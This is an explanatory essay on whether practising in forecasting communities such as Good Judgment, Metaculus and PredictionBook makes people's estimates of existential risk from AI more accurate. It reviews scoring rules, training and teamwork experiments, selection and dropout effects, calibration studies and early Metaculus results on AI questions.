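# Does forecasting practice in online communities make beliefs about existential risk from AI more accurate?

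## What is being practised, and what would count as improvement

Members of online forecasting communities publish numerical probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcome is clear. They might forecast an election result, the price of oil or an AI model's performance on a mathematics test. They argue over the numbers and change them as news comes in, and each member builds a track record over hundreds of questions. The practice has academic roots. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock of 284 experts on world affairs, who made roughly 29,000 predictions. The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. Tournaments with public winners and losers came afterwards, partly to find out how well people could do if they tried.

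Many members of these communities also hold views on existential risk from AI, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An estimate of this chance, often half-jokingly called P(doom), takes the same form as other forecasts, a percentage with a date attached. No platform has ever scored one against the outcome, so there can only be indirect evidence on whether practice in forecasting things like elections and oil prices makes these estimates more accurate.

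The estimates vary widely. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on such risks, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 answers in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. The question named no cause, and the respondents were already worried enough to attend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a different event, an AI-related global catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. In that survey, from May and June 2026, the median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In September 2026, the columnist Tim Harford compared two more estimates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic,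 had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The AI systems that forecast for the Automatic AI Risks Outlook project put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Hubinger's figure is at least twice theirs, even though it is for a far worse event and a shorter period.

Some of the gap comes from how the question is worded. In the comments under the February survey, a participant posting as Buck put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also mostly agreed with another participant, Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time (within 300 years, on Greenblatt's definition). Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction by this route, so Buck could honestly answer 35% or 9%, depending on whether the question was about takeover or extinction.

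### The communities and their routine

Good Judgment began as a university research project, won a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, and became a company with a public site, Good Judgment Open. Staff there post a question with a deadline and criteria for settling it, usually from press reports. A member enters a probability, can write out the reasons, sees the recent consensus and other people's comments, and can revise the forecast at any time. According to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a forecast stands until the member replaces it, and the site scores every day on which it stood. Members therefore score better if they are right early, and they cannot withdraw a forecast that is going badly.

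Metaculus, a public benefit corporation, runs much the same cycle. It combines members' forecasts into a community prediction, a median weighted toward recent forecasts. Members stake no money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists leaderboards, prizes and the wish to be right among their motives. A member could score decently by copying the community prediction, so Metaculus hides it at first on many tournament questions.

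Manifold is a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the probability. Its users write their own questions and trade in play money. It ended a sweepstakes programme in February 2025, according to Ahmed's *Manifold Predictions Review*, and has paid no cash since. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* treats the play money as a disguised reputation score, because a trader's profits track forecasting skill.

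Much of the argument about existential risk from AI takes place on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Writers state odds, readers challenge the definitions, and occasionally someone proposes a bet, as one commenter did to Buck and Greenblatt. Neither forum keeps a general score of its members' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute recruits people for forecasting studies. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022, and since 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which produced the 2% and 10% above. LEAP repeatedly surveys experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions.

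### How the scores work

The commonest measure is the Brier score. Write p for the probability a forecaster gave and o for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over N questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Suppose someone gives three events 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens.

| Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
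| 80% | Yes | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 30% | No | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 10% | No | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Mean | | 0.047 | −0.23 |

A person who says 50% to everything gets 0.25, so 0.047 is good, though three questions prove nothing.

Published scores use different scales, so they can't always be compared directly. Good Judgment adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score on a yes/no question. On its scale, which runs from 0 to 2, the same three forecasts score 0.093 and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5. Other writers halve the sum, as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) does. The Good Judgment studies use the 0-to-2 scale.

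The Brier score has a property that makes it fit for training people: honesty is the best policy. If a forecaster believes p and reports q, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and the first term disappears only when q equals p. Statisticians call a rule like this proper. Plausible-looking rules can fail the test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the case of a rule that pays forecasters the probability they put on whatever happened. Someone predicting whether a fair die will show a six believes 17%, but would earn more on average by saying 5%.

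The second term, p(1 − p), does not depend on the forecast. It is large for coin flips and tiny for near-certainties, so a raw Brier score depends heavily on which questions a person chose to answer. *Scoring Rules*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, lists this as a defect of comparing people by their average score.

Metaculus bases its scores on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A perfect score is zero, and all others are negative. The log score differs most from the Brier score when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. If an event happens after someone gave it a 1% chance, the log score is −4.6. If they gave it 0.1%, the log score is −6.9, while the Brier score rises only from 0.980 to 0.998. This difference matters little for ordinary political questions, but for existential risk, where one person may say 1% and another 0.1%,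 the choice of rule determines whether their scores differ appreciably. Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes/no questions, because a forecast of zero for something that then happened would score minus infinity.

A single score mixes two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. A forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration, no discrimination and a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster can divide the days into two equal groups, one with rain on 60% of days and one with no rain, and gives forecasts of 60% and 0%. This forecaster is just as well calibrated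 but discriminates better, and gets a better score of 0.12. If the second forecaster divides the days equally well but is overconfident, saying 90% and 10%, the score worsens to 0.17.

Superforecasters are clearly better than regular forecasters at discrimination, which means telling what will happen from what will not. A study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that they could do this about as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

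Rain is an easy example because the question is the same every day. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the usual formulas for splitting a Brier score into components such as calibration assume repeated forecasts of one kind of event, whereas tournaments mix topics and time horizons and let people update their forecasts. A platform's overall calibration can therefore look excellent even if its forecasts on AI questions, a small share of the total, are consistently too low or too high.

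### Learning, selection and aggregation

A community's mean Brier score could fall from 0.20 to 0.15 over three years because its members learned to forecast better, which would be improvement through practice. The score could also fall without such improvement if the questions became easier, the community selected its best forecasters or lost its worst, or it found a better way to combine members' forecasts.

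Aggregating forecasts can improve accuracy even if no forecaster has learned anything. If three people give an event 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens, their individual Brier scores average 0.117, while the mean of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09 (lower is better). The gap equals the variance of the three forecasts, and such a gap appears whenever people disagree, however little they know. So a good community prediction is weak evidence that the typical member forecasts well, and even weaker evidence that the member has improved.

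Superforecasters are selected for their past accuracy. Each year, the Good Judgment Project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams, and their accuracy held up the following year instead of falling back towards the average. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the company also recruits strong performers from Good Judgment Open. The lasting advantage shows that the tournament found real skill, but not whether it created any.

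Calibration training tries to produce learning directly. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes an app with thousands of practice questions, on topics including trivia, simple sums and politics, which shows the user a score immediately after each answer. Such quick and plentiful feedback is about as favourable as feedback gets. Tetlock and colleagues report from their own project that training gave an advantage of about 10%, and that the best aggregation method gave a further 35% over plain averaging.

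Platform leaderboards do little to distinguish the routes, because most of them measure people against one another. Metaculus's Peer score is the average difference between a member's log score and everyone else's, so the Peer scores of all participants on a question add up to zero, and the average would stay the same even if every member became twice as accurate. When one member's score rises, it may be because that member has improved or because newcomers are worse.

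Since about 2025, improvement has also been harder to interpret because many forecasters are AI systems or people who use them. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and others came second and fifth. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, notes that its professional forecasters use language models too, and cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant raised accuracy by 24% to 28%. Better scores on a platform in 2026 may therefore reflect better software as much as better judgment. This is less of a problem with older data and with experiments that assign some people to practise and others not to.

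### From short questions to extinction

Even if practice clearly improves people's scores on short-term questions, it may not make their beliefs about extinction more accurate. The improvement might not extend to questions about AI, and better scores on those questions might not mean more accurate beliefs about extinction.

There is already some evidence that skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls AI an anomaly, a field in which top forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated progress year after year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One explanation is that the usual method of good forecasters, starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting a little, fails on AI. People reasoning from a big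 idea, such as the steady returns to building larger models, have done better. Another explanation is correlated bad luck. If all AI capabilities move together, the misses from 2022 to 2026 amount to something like one miss, which even a good forecaster could make. If the first explanation is right, practising on hundreds of questions about elections trains a habit that does harm on AI questions, and more practice could make a forecaster worse at them.

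The gap between AI questions and extinction is wider. Most practice questions resolve within months, while beliefs about extinction usually cover the period to 2100. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* said that Metaculus had only eight questions at the time on which a forecast made five years ahead could be checked. Extinction is also unprecedented, so the habit of starting from past frequencies pulls the estimate towards zero regardless of the facts about AI. Harford calls the standard remedy for vague predictions, which is to set a deadline and wait, "not wholly satisfactory" for a prediction that everyone dies.

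A change of mind cannot by itself count as improvement. A forecaster who joins a community, reads the comments and moves P(doom) from 30% to 5%, or from 5% to 30%, may have learned something or may have drifted towards the community's median. Judging whether the change is an improvement requires an outside check, which could be an experiment that randomly assigned who practised, a track record on AI questions that have resolved, or the outcome of a nearer event that bears on existential risk.

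## The Good Judgment Project: randomised tests of training and teamwork

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded from 2011 to 2015. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate daily probabilities for events around the world. The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Don Moore ran one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four. The project's researchers decided at random who would receive training and who would work in a team, so differences in accuracy between the groups could not simply reflect who had chosen to train.

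### The volunteers and their questions

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. Of those who qualified, 83% were men and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. The first year began with 2,246 people, of whom 1,593 stated probabilities and the rest traded in prediction markets. Anyone who answered at least 25 questions received $150 for that year, regardless of accuracy.

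Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012 and whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The 199 questions of the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that IARPA wanted events with a middling chance of happening and regarded questions with probabilities below 10% or above 90% as too easy. Many estimates of existential risk from AI are below 10%, so the tournament hardly tested the ability to tell 5% from 1% or 0.1%, which those estimates require.

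In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to probability training, scenario training or no training. They also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25. Most of those who returned the next year kept their assignment. Everyone could choose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each person's score with other people's scores on the same question.

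### CHAMPS KNOW

The training took less than an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) follows it through all four years. It began as two separate modules. Probability training covered base rates (how often similar things have happened before), averaging several estimates, statistical models and common biases. Scenario training taught people to question assumptions and imagine the best and worst cases, which was closer to what intelligence analysts already learned. By the third year the researchers had merged the modules and extended them into ten pieces of advice under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The right-hand column shows how each might apply to the Berlusconi question.

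| Letter | Principle | On whether Berlusconi leaves office |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | Count how often similar governments fell within four months |
| H | Hunt for the right information | Find out which votes are coming up |
| A | Adjust and update when appropriate | Raise the forecast if a coalition partner defects |
| M | Mathematical and statistical models | Check any model of how long governments last |
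| P | Post-mortem analysis | Work out afterwards what went wrong or right |
| S | Select the right questions | Skip it if Italian politics is a mystery |
| K | Know the power players | Ask who could bring him down, and whether they want to |
| N | Norms and protocols of institutions | Learn how a confidence vote works |
| O | Other perspectives | Read people with different politics |
| W | Wildcards | Leave some room for a scandal or an illness |

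In the fourth year, S came to stand for advice on how much effort to give each question. Trained forecasters that year could also tick boxes to show which principles they had used, and Chang and colleagues compared the ticks with the forecasters' scores. Comparison classes were the only principle whose reported use was associated with significantly better forecasts. Post-mortems were associated with worse forecasts, probably because people write them after a forecast has gone badly. The political advice showed no benefit.

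People chose their own boxes, so this is a correlation, and comparison classes may simply be easier to find on easy questions.

Counting similar cases can also worsen a forecaster's score. In September 2011 the project asked whether government forces would be in a lethal clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Its best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the historical rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A low forecast can be reasonable even when the event happens, so one such case is only weak evidence against the method.

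### What a 10% improvement amounts to

Chang and colleagues say in their summary that the gain from training was 6% to 11%, but their figures show 12% in the second year. The scores below are on the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better. The first-year score is for probability training; scenario training gave an 11% gain that year.

| Year | Score, untrained | Score, trained | Gain | Forecasts per question, untrained | Forecasts per question, trained |
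|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 1.35 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 1.90 | 4.27 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 2.53 | 3.11 |

Someone who answers yes/no questions with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.42, the same as the untrained average in the first year. Someone who is 75% sure and right 75% of the time scores 0.375, which is 11% better. Over twenty questions, the second person gets fifteen right instead of fourteen. An improvement at the low end of the range, from 0.34 to 0.32, is like going from 78% to 80%, or about one more right answer in sixty. This is a good improvement for an hour's work, but it would not turn a poor forecaster into an excellent one.

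Moore and colleagues compared how confident the project's forecasters were in the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome happened. Among forecasters who worked alone, training raised the share of correct answers only from 60.7% to 61.5%. It cut overconfidence, the excess of confidence over accuracy, from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0, mostly by making people less confident.

This cannot fully explain the gain, though. Being 4.3 points too confident on every yes/no question would add less than 0.004 to a forecaster's score, about a tenth of the first-year gain. Either some people's errors were much larger than the average, or trained forecasters also improved at discrimination. Mellers and colleagues found such an improvement in both years.

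### Better judgment or more effort?

The project scored standing forecasts every day, as Good Judgment Open does. Suppose two people each give 60% to an event on the first day of a hundred-day question, and the event happens. One never returns and scores 0.32. The other sees some news halfway through, raises their forecast to 90%, and averages 0.17. Lower scores are better, so the second person does better only because they kept following the news.

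Trained people returned to their forecasts more often, as the table shows, so some of their advantage could come from paying more attention. This would matter a great deal for beliefs about extinction by 2100, because forecasters cannot improve those beliefs by waiting until the answer is nearly known.

Three findings suggest that attention accounts for only part of the gain. The gap in revisions was smallest in the second year, when training helped most, and widest in the third, when it helped least. In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported spending no more time on the task than the others (3.7 hours a week against 4.1). Chang and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect came through the number of forecasts per question. On a scale adjusted for question difficulty, this part was about 0.02 of a total difference of 0.12 in the first year and 0.02 of 0.09 in the third. It was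 not statistically significant in the other two years.

Mellers and colleagues similarly adjusted for the number of forecasts and the date of the first one, and training still helped in both years. These adjustments are weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because nobody randomly assigned people to revise often, and those who do may be more motivated or intelligent.

Forecasts from a question's first week offer a cleaner test, because little news has come in. In the first year, probability training improved the scores of these forecasts from 0.44 to 0.40 among people working alone and from 0.42 to 0.35 in teams. In the second year, it again improved solo forecasters' scores by 0.04, but trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones. The overall effect that year was significant only in the middle of the period a question was open.

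In a later reanalysis, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at the first forecast each person explained in writing on each question. In this sample, training changed how people reasoned but did not reliably make them more accurate. Writing an explanation was optional, so the untrained people who wrote one may already have been careful, which could hide a benefit from training. Even so, the evidence that training improves a first, unrevised judgment looks weaker than the evidence that it improves the daily score.

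Training may also have helped simply by encouraging people, whatever its content. In Chang and colleagues' first-year sample, probability training and scenario training worked equally well, despite their different content. Mellers and colleagues, who counted more of the participants, found probability training better. In a later IARPA competition, the control group read popular articles about forecasting while others took about half an hour of training. According to *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), the trained group had not been more accurate beforehand, but was afterwards, by a little over half a standard deviation. So the content seems to matter. But people who saw an animated version of the material also did better than people who saw a static one, which suggests that engagement matters too.

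Dropout could also have inflated the measured gain from training. Only 7% of participants left in the first year and 3% in the second, but Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions. In the first year, 152 untrained people passed this threshold, compared with 119 people who had probability training. If the two groups started out equal in size, the analysis is missing 33 more people from the trained group. If those 33 had all scored at the untrained average, the adjusted gain would shrink from 0.12 to about 0.09. If they had scored a standard deviation worse than that, it would shrink to 0.03.

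Such a bad case is unlikely, because Mellers and colleagues included nearly all of the 1,593 people who stated probabilities and still found a clear effect. Their second-year comparison was also biased against training, since some people in the untrained group had taken scenario training the year before. So it is reasonable to believe that the training improved scores. The size of the effect is less certain, and so is the share of it that would remain if each person could forecast only once.

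### Practice and ability

For members of a forecasting community, who may never take a course, the effect of practice matters more than the effect of training, but the results on practice are disappointing. Chang and colleagues compared newcomers with people who had already forecast for at least a year. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both scored 0.39. In the third year, the veterans were slightly worse, at 0.36 against 0.33. Moore and colleagues likewise found that calibration was good from the start and did not differ between people with one, two and three years in the tournament.

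The comparison is a little unfair to veterans because the project moved its best performers out of the ordinary groups each year. But people who stay for a second year are probably keener than average, which should have helped the veterans.

Chang and colleagues do report a benefit from "targeted practice", their term for the number of forecasts a person makes per question. People who made more forecasts per question had better scores in every year, though the link was much weaker in the last two. The term is somewhat misleading, because revising improves a daily score even if it teaches the forecaster nothing, as the example of the two newspaper readers shows. The finding fits with other evidence that accurate forecasters make small, frequent revisions, but it doesn't show that revising improves their judgment on later questions.

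Cognitive ability contributed separately to accuracy. The researchers combined tests of numeracy, abstract reasoning and the tendency to question a tempting first answer, and higher scorers forecast better in all four years. They did not consistently gain more from the training, however. Measures of motivation, such as grit, did not reliably predict accuracy. Ability, training and the number of forecasts people made per question together explained only 10% to 20% of the differences in accuracy between people.

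### Teams

Teamwork helped more than training did. In the second year, for forecasts made in the middle of a question's life, untrained people working alone scored 0.39, trained people working alone 0.36, untrained teams 0.32, and trained teams 0.28. Untrained teams were also more accurate than untrained individuals in the first week (0.38 against 0.46) and the last (0.16 against 0.26). Within teams, people who commented more were more accurate, although the correlation was modest.

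Much research on groups had led psychologists to expect problems in teams, because members may defer to a confident colleague, suppress disagreement or leave the work to others. Moore and colleagues suspect these teams avoided such problems because their members met only online, were not friends or colleagues, and had no goal except accuracy. The project had also taught them how to criticise one another constructively, so the experiment tested the combined effect of teamwork and coaching in teamwork.

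It is less clear whether being in a team improves members' own judgment. Just seeing the spread of other people's forecasts improved scores in the first year, though by less than joining a team, and copying the crowd may explain that gain. Team members also exchanged articles and reasons, which might teach them something lasting, but the experiment did not test how well they forecast alone afterwards.

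### How far the superforecasters' lead persisted

The first elite teams were made up of the 60 best forecasters from the first year, five from each experimental group. People selected for high scores usually do less well the next time, because their scores were partly luck. If luck accounted for half of the variation in first-year scores, a forecaster two standard deviations above average would be expected to be only one above average the following year. Some of the experts whom Tetlock and colleagues consulted predicted this regression to the mean.

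*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that superforecasters did not regress toward the mean for two years in a row. In the second year, they scored 0.25 in a question's first week and 0.07 in its last, while trained ordinary teams scored 0.40 and 0.16. In the terms of the earlier example, the first-week gap is like the gap between being right 85% and 72% of the time.

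This can't show that luck played no part in the first year, because the project changed the superforecasters' circumstances just as it began to measure whether their accuracy would last. They had a flattering title and excellent teammates, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. These changes could have improved their accuracy enough to hide a fall towards the average. The project could have checked this by leaving some of the top 60 where they were, without telling them how well they had done. In 2014 Tetlock and colleagues were still planning experiments on the effect of the title.

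Evidence from ordinary participants suggests that much of the skill was real. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people and found that individual accuracy was surprisingly consistent over two years. Karvetski and colleagues compared several predictors of a person's accuracy in a season, including the quality of their written reasoning, and found that accuracy in the previous season was the best predictor. People who forecast political questions well one year are therefore likely to do so again the next year.

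### An experiment on political attitudes

Nearly everything above concerns answers that someone eventually scored. Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes asked whether forecasting also changes political attitudes, which nobody scores. According to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), people tend to talk about politics in stark alternatives, such as a president either starting a ruinous trade war or saving the nation's factories. A tournament makes them turn such claims into probabilities and keep track of their accuracy. This might make them humbler, much as being asked to explain how a policy works can show people that they don't really know.

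*Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers recruited people willing to join a tournament, then randomly assigned some to make forecasts and others to a control group that did not. One question asked whether President Trump would announce a withdrawal from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in his first hundred days. By the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies than the control group. They also saw their political opponents as less extreme.

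Good Judgment reports that people who "actively engaged" in forecasting were less polarised. If the analysis left out people who were assigned to forecast but lost interest, the two groups were no longer strictly comparable, because open-minded people may be more likely to keep forecasting. The attitudes were also self-reported, and people who have spent months in a study about careful judgment may want to sound careful.

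Taken at face value, the result suggests that forecasting practice can affect beliefs beyond the questions that get scored. But the effect spread only from forecasts about American politics to opinions about American politics. The researchers also measured how moderate those opinions were, which is not a reliable guide to their accuracy, and Harford points out that centrism is not always a virtue.

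## Metaculus and other open platforms: experience, calibration and the record on AI questions

Members of open platforms choose what to forecast, how often to return and when to stop, so their records are weaker evidence about cause and effect than the Good Judgment Project's experiments. But the records cover more years and include questions about AI.

### Frequent forecasters score better

PredictionBook is a forecasting site, open since 2008, where anyone can post a prediction or judge whether one came true. Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, analysed 47,548 predictions by 1,846 of its users, a third of whom made only one. Brier scores in this section use the 0 to 1 scale, on which always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

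| Predictions made | People | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 615 | 0.245 | 48% |
| 2–4 | 545 | 0.228 | 39% |
| 5–10 | 258 | 0.212 | 31% |
| 11–25 | 182 | 0.190 | 22% |
| 26–100 | 170 | 0.167 | 11% |
| Over 100 | 76 | 0.153 | 6% |

The last column shows how far each group's forecasts would have to move towards 50% to earn the best score. A forecast of 90% should have been about 71% for people who made one prediction and about 88% for the most frequent forecasters. After this correction, the first group would still have scored 0.220 and the second 0.152, so overconfidence accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between them.

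The table could show scores improving with the number of predictions even if nobody had learned anything. Suppose half of the people who join a site always score 0.25 and the other half always score 0.15. If the weaker half leave after three predictions and the stronger half stay for a hundred, the average score will fall steeply as the number of predictions rises, although no individual has improved.

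Evidence from tournaments makes this explanation plausible. Karvetski and colleagues found that leaving out people who had forecast very little generally improved the combined forecast, probably in part because accurate forecasters are more active. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that intelligence, measured before anyone made a forecast, consistently predicted accuracy.

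Dillon also compared users' early and late predictions. The 76 users with more than 100 predictions scored no better on their last 50 (0.156) than on their first 50 (0.153). The later questions may have been harder, because the scores of all users on the same two sets of questions worsened from 0.147 to 0.156. The frequent forecasters thus went from slightly behind users overall to level with them. They may have learned, or the users they were compared with may have become weaker.

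A reviewer suggested that people might learn the most useful lessons within their first 10 predictions. Dillon therefore took everyone who had made at least 50 predictions and compared their first 10 with their next 40. Their score improved from 0.159 to 0.153, while the score of all users on the same questions improved from 0.145 to 0.142.

People who went on to make at least 50 predictions already scored 0.159 on their first ten, while people who stopped after five to ten predictions scored 0.212. The two groups answered different questions, and some of the persistent forecasters had probably practised elsewhere. Still, most of the apparent learning curve seems to reflect a difference in accuracy that existed when people joined.

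### What it would take to detect learning

Luck alone could produce changes as small as these. Someone who says 80% on every question, and is right 80% of the time, scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong. Over 50 questions, that person's average score will typically differ from the expected 0.16 by about 0.03, and their averages on two sets of 50 will typically differ by about 0.05. Averaging over 76 people reduces this second figure to a little under 0.006, if their errors are independent.

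The change from 0.153 to 0.156 is therefore compatible with a small gain in accuracy, a small loss or no change. An hour of training in the Good Judgment Project produced a gain of about 10%. A gain of that size would probably have been visible here unless the later questions were harder.

In a proper test, researchers would pay newcomers to keep forecasting, so that the weak ones did not drop out of the data. They would make the early and late questions equally difficult, or score forecasts on both against a fixed opponent, such as a computer program. They would count only each person's first forecast on a question, so that revisions could not explain a better score.

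They would also have to measure practice by how many of a forecaster's questions have resolved, because forecasters learn little from a prediction until they know the outcome. Many of the frequent users' first 50 predictions were probably still open when they made the 50th.

Finally, some randomly chosen newcomers would have to wait before starting. The training experiment in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* had most of this structure, but a test of practice would need a year of forecasting instead of half an hour of training.

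### Calibration exercises and yearly contests

Some members of these communities practise calibration separately from forecasting. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has funded work on AI risk, offers a free app called Calibrate Your Judgment, which has thousands of practice questions and gives instant feedback. Experiments with this kind of feedback have had mixed results.

*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose which of two cities had the larger population and said how confident they were. One group received no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third also saw a score based on a modified log score and a summary of their over- or underconfidence. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People who were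 more open to evidence against their own views were better calibrated, but they did not improve more than others did.

Longer courses may do better, at least on some tasks. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population, and judged true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. Their ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better afterwards. But they had already been underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more so. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence generally without improving the analysts' sense of what they knew. The study had no control group, but if the analysts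 had simply become better at judging what they knew, their confidence on the true-or-false statements should have risen.

A general loss of confidence moves every estimate of existential risk from AI towards 50%, whatever the facts about AI. It would raise an estimate of 1% and lower one of 95%. Past frequencies have the opposite effect on low estimates, pulling them down.

Some evidence suggests that calibration training carries over to real forecasts. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) reports modest gains from an app that took less than half an hour to use, among 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about American college football. In 1997, Douglas Hubbard, whose firm sells the course that the Canadian analysts took, trained 16 technology analysts and asked them about 20 developments in their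 industry. They were close to perfectly calibrated, while 16 of their clients, who had no training, were very overconfident. But the training was not randomly assigned, and the analysts may have been better calibrated than their clients even without it.

In one LessWrong reader survey, 1,141 people answered ten trivia questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. On average they expected 4.8 correct answers and got 4.4. The 127 people with at least 1,000 points from other users' votes had a smaller gap, expecting 5.0 and getting 4.8. People with very high scores on intelligence or university admission tests had an equally small gap, so the forum may have attracted well-calibrated people rather than improved their calibration. The evidence is also thin, since dropping a single question would have almost eliminated the overconfidence of the 127 people.

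The errors on individual questions were larger. Only 7% of respondents could name the bestselling video game, though their average confidence was 22%. For a question about a Norse god, 87% were right and average confidence was 75%. Even well-calibrated people can look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because nobody knows beforehand which questions will turn out to be hard. Someone who gives 80% to ten answers and gets eight right is perfectly calibrated, but looks badly overconfident on the two they missed. A forecasting community can look overconfident about AI in the same way if someone checks its calibration only on the questions that ended in a surprise.

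Yearly contests avoid some of these difficulties because everyone answers the same questions at about the same time. Metaculus hosts one for the blog Astral Codex Ten, with questions on geopolitics, technology and economics and $10,000 in prizes for 2025. Entrants had to forecast by 31 January, so they couldn't gain an advantage by following the news for the rest of the year. But an entrant's rank, like a Peer score, may improve from one year to the next only because more beginners have joined. The contest also gives feedback only once a year, so it trains forecasters slowly.

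Feedback may also be unreliable when people score their own forecasts. Open Philanthropy asks its grant staff to forecast the outcomes of their grants. It warns that forecasters typically score their own predictions, and that the scored forecasts may not be representative of the rest.

### The first scores on AI questions

By July 2021, Metaculus had resolved 64 questions with some bearing on the pace of AI progress. Of these, 41 were yes/no questions, 16 asked for a number and 7 asked for a date.

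A quarter of the way through the life of the yes/no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.203, almost exactly what would be expected if the same forecasts were perfectly calibrated. But the forecasts leaned towards "yes". The community expected 17 or 18 of the 41 developments to happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent and the forecasts correct, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been only 2.5%. The questions were not independent, however, since one slow year in AI could have turned several answers to "no" at once.

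The results on numerical questions were worse. The true value should fall inside the middle half of a well-calibrated forecast about half the time, but it did so on only 2 of the 16 questions. Progress was faster than Metaculus had predicted on eight questions and slower on the other eight, so the forecasters were overconfident but not consistently biased. One of the misses was the price of graphics chips, which jumped when demand from bitcoin miners surged.

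Six of the seven scored developments happened earlier than predicted, but this is weak evidence of bias because developments that were running late had not yet happened and so had not been scored.

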